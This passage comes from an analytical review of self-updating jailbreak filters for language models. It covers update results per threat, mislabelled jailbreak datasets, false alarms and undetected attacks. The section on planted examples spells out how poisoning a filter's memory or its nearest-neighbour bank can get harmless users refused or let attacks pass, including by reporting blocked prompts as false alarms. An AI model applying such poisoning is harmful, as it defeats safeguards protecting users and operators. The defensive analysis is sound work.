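The second rule is a regression test that compares each version only with the previous one, so detection of an old threat could fall by almost five points at every release without breaking the rule. Comparing each new version with the best earlier result as well would prevent this.

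A round took 16 hours, or 24 with reinforcement learning, and about two of those hours were human work. The company's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. These times don't include the period before anyone noticed the threat. In two months from April 2026, the system completed updates for 14 of 15 threats. It failed twice on the other one, an attack in a language with little training data, and the blue team took over.

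*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* gives results for six of the threats. The AdaptiveGuard column shows its F1 after it received the same generated data for the four threats on which its detector had raised an alarm:

| Threat | F1 before any updates | F1 after its own update | F1 after all six updates | AdaptiveGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests rewritten in classical Chinese | 72.7% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 93.6% |
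| False territorial claims | 21.6% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 18.8% |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 70.1% |
| Help with gambling | 52.4% | 98.6% | 98.2% | 86.4% |
| Role-play | 84.1% | 98.4% | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| Requests disguised as mathematics | 58.0% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 92.5% |

Later updates largely preserved earlier gains. On six public safety benchmarks, the final version scored between 0.2 points lower and 3.0 points higher than the original.

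The F1 scores don't show that the original filter had a different problem in each case. It caught only 43% of the harmful gambling requests. On role-play, it caught 97% of attacks but also flagged 67% of the harmless prompts, so the update mostly had to reduce false alarms. After the update, the false positive rates were 1.5% for gambling and 1.7% for role-play. These are large improvements on difficult prompts, though the rates would still be too high if they applied to all traffic.

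Sangfor evaluated its own product, mostly on traffic from its own service. It also recreated three published attacks to check whether the results held elsewhere, and the final version's F1 on them ranged from 92.4% to 97.1%. This is good evidence that the filter learned more than the style of Sangfor's traffic, but it covers only the three jailbreak techniques, not the three new subjects.

### Mislabelled and planted examples

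The labels in public collections of attacks can be a poor fit for a safety filter. Piet and colleagues examined 2,674 different prompts labelled as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub and kept only about a third. The rest included harmless prompts, harmful requests with no jailbreak, and instructions for people using the jailbreaks. They also excluded many role-play stories written for a single purpose because they wanted reusable jailbreaks, so not every excluded prompt was mislabelled.

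In a similarity filter, each wrong label affects nearby prompts. A harmless story stored as an attack can block other stories, and an attack stored as safe can let its variants through. GuardrailAgent's updates could introduce such errors, because the system picks public datasets by popularity and extracts their prompts without human review. AdaptiveGuard's design also carries this risk. In a service with 100 attacks per million prompts, a detector that flags 3.5% of safe prompts would flag about 35,000 safe prompts. If the system trained on every flagged prompt as an attack, almost all its new training data would be mislabeled.

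Someone can also plant bad examples on purpose. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Membrane*, tested this on a filter with an updatable memory. Each entry describes when to block a type of attack and when to allow a harmless request that resembles it. An LLM reads the relevant entries before it judges a prompt. The researchers added poisoned entries at a rate of 20% and pursued two goals, making the filter refuse harmless requests and making it accept harmful ones:

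| Method of poisoning | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 2.1% |
| Through the normal feedback process | 15.4% | 2.5% |
| Directly into the memory | 32.1% | 2.1% |
| Directly, with low weight for unchecked entries | 10.8% | 2.1% |

The two columns come from separate tests. Poisoning was much better at getting honest users blocked than at letting attacks through, probably because the LLM treats the entries as advice and can still recognise a harmful request.

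A nearest-neighbour vote has no such safeguard, because the stored labels decide the result. SALLIE's text filter on Phi-3.5 uses five neighbours and a threshold of 0.65. If an attacker gets two near-copies of an attack into the bank as safe examples, at most three of the five neighbours can be malicious, so the score is at most 0.6 and the attack passes. The attacker might do this by reporting blocked prompts as false alarms, if the operator adds such reports without checking them.

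To limit the damage, Choi and colleagues multiplied each entry's similarity by a weight based on its source. An unchecked entry with a similarity of 0.9 and a weight of 0.1 scores only 0.09, so it ranks below a trusted entry with a similarity of 0.5. In the test, the filter never retrieved the planted entries. But the same rule would also rank genuine examples of a new attack lower until someone had checked them, leaving the filter exposed to that attack for longer. Sangfor accepts a similar delay by requiring human confirmation, partly to make poisoning harder.

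### False alarms after updates

A filter can become too strict even when it learns from correctly labelled attacks. Choi and colleagues left one attack method out of the filter's memory, then let the filter learn from a stream containing both attacks of that kind and matching harmless requests. The filter classified each request before learning from it. They repeated this for six attacks on two benchmarks, and refusals of harmless requests rose in 11 of the 12 tests.

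Refusals of harmless tasks rose most, from 5.1% to 17.0%, in the test of persuasion attacks on AgentHarm, a collection of tasks for AI agents. The share of harmful tasks accepted fell from 73.9% to 34.5%. Half of the requests in this test were attacks, so the trade-off looks worthwhile there, but it could be unacceptable in a service where nearly every request is harmless.

The harmless counterparts help limit this problem. Removing the learning from pairs raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.3% to 26.2% on AgentHarm. But a live attack doesn't arrive with a matching harmless request, so the operator has to write or generate one.

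The safe prompts used to recheck the filter after an update should therefore include some that resemble the new attack. The operator also has to retest the filter on every older family, since updates can weaken detection of other attacks, as they did with MTK.

### Attacks that no one notices

An automatic update cycle can only learn from attacks that some part of the system has detected. *AdaptiveGuard* tested its updates on 992 jailbreaks that its detector had found. The 58 jailbreaks that the detector missed would never have triggered an update, so the high detection rates measured after the updates don't apply to them.

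*GuardrailAgent* adds a prompt to its bank when its prompt check misses the attack but its answer check catches the model's harmful answer. Among attacks that produced harmful answers, the prompt check missed 13.7%, and the answer check caught only 15.9% of the missed attacks. About five in six of these would therefore stay out of the bank unless another source supplied them. Peng and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the operator can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards.

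Reviewing a random sample of the prompts that the filter passed doesn't depend on any detector, but it takes a lot of work. If one passed prompt in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer who reads 1,000 has about a 10% chance of seeing one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 30,000, and would still have to recognise the attack.

Checking the model's answers first can make the search much shorter. When Piet and colleagues looked for jailbreaks among about 19,700 presumed ordinary WildChat prompts, they read only the 1,200 whose answers a moderation service had flagged as toxic. They found 54 jailbreaks, about one in 22 of the prompts they read. This search misses attacks whose answers the service doesn't flag, so an operator who uses it still needs to check some prompts at random.
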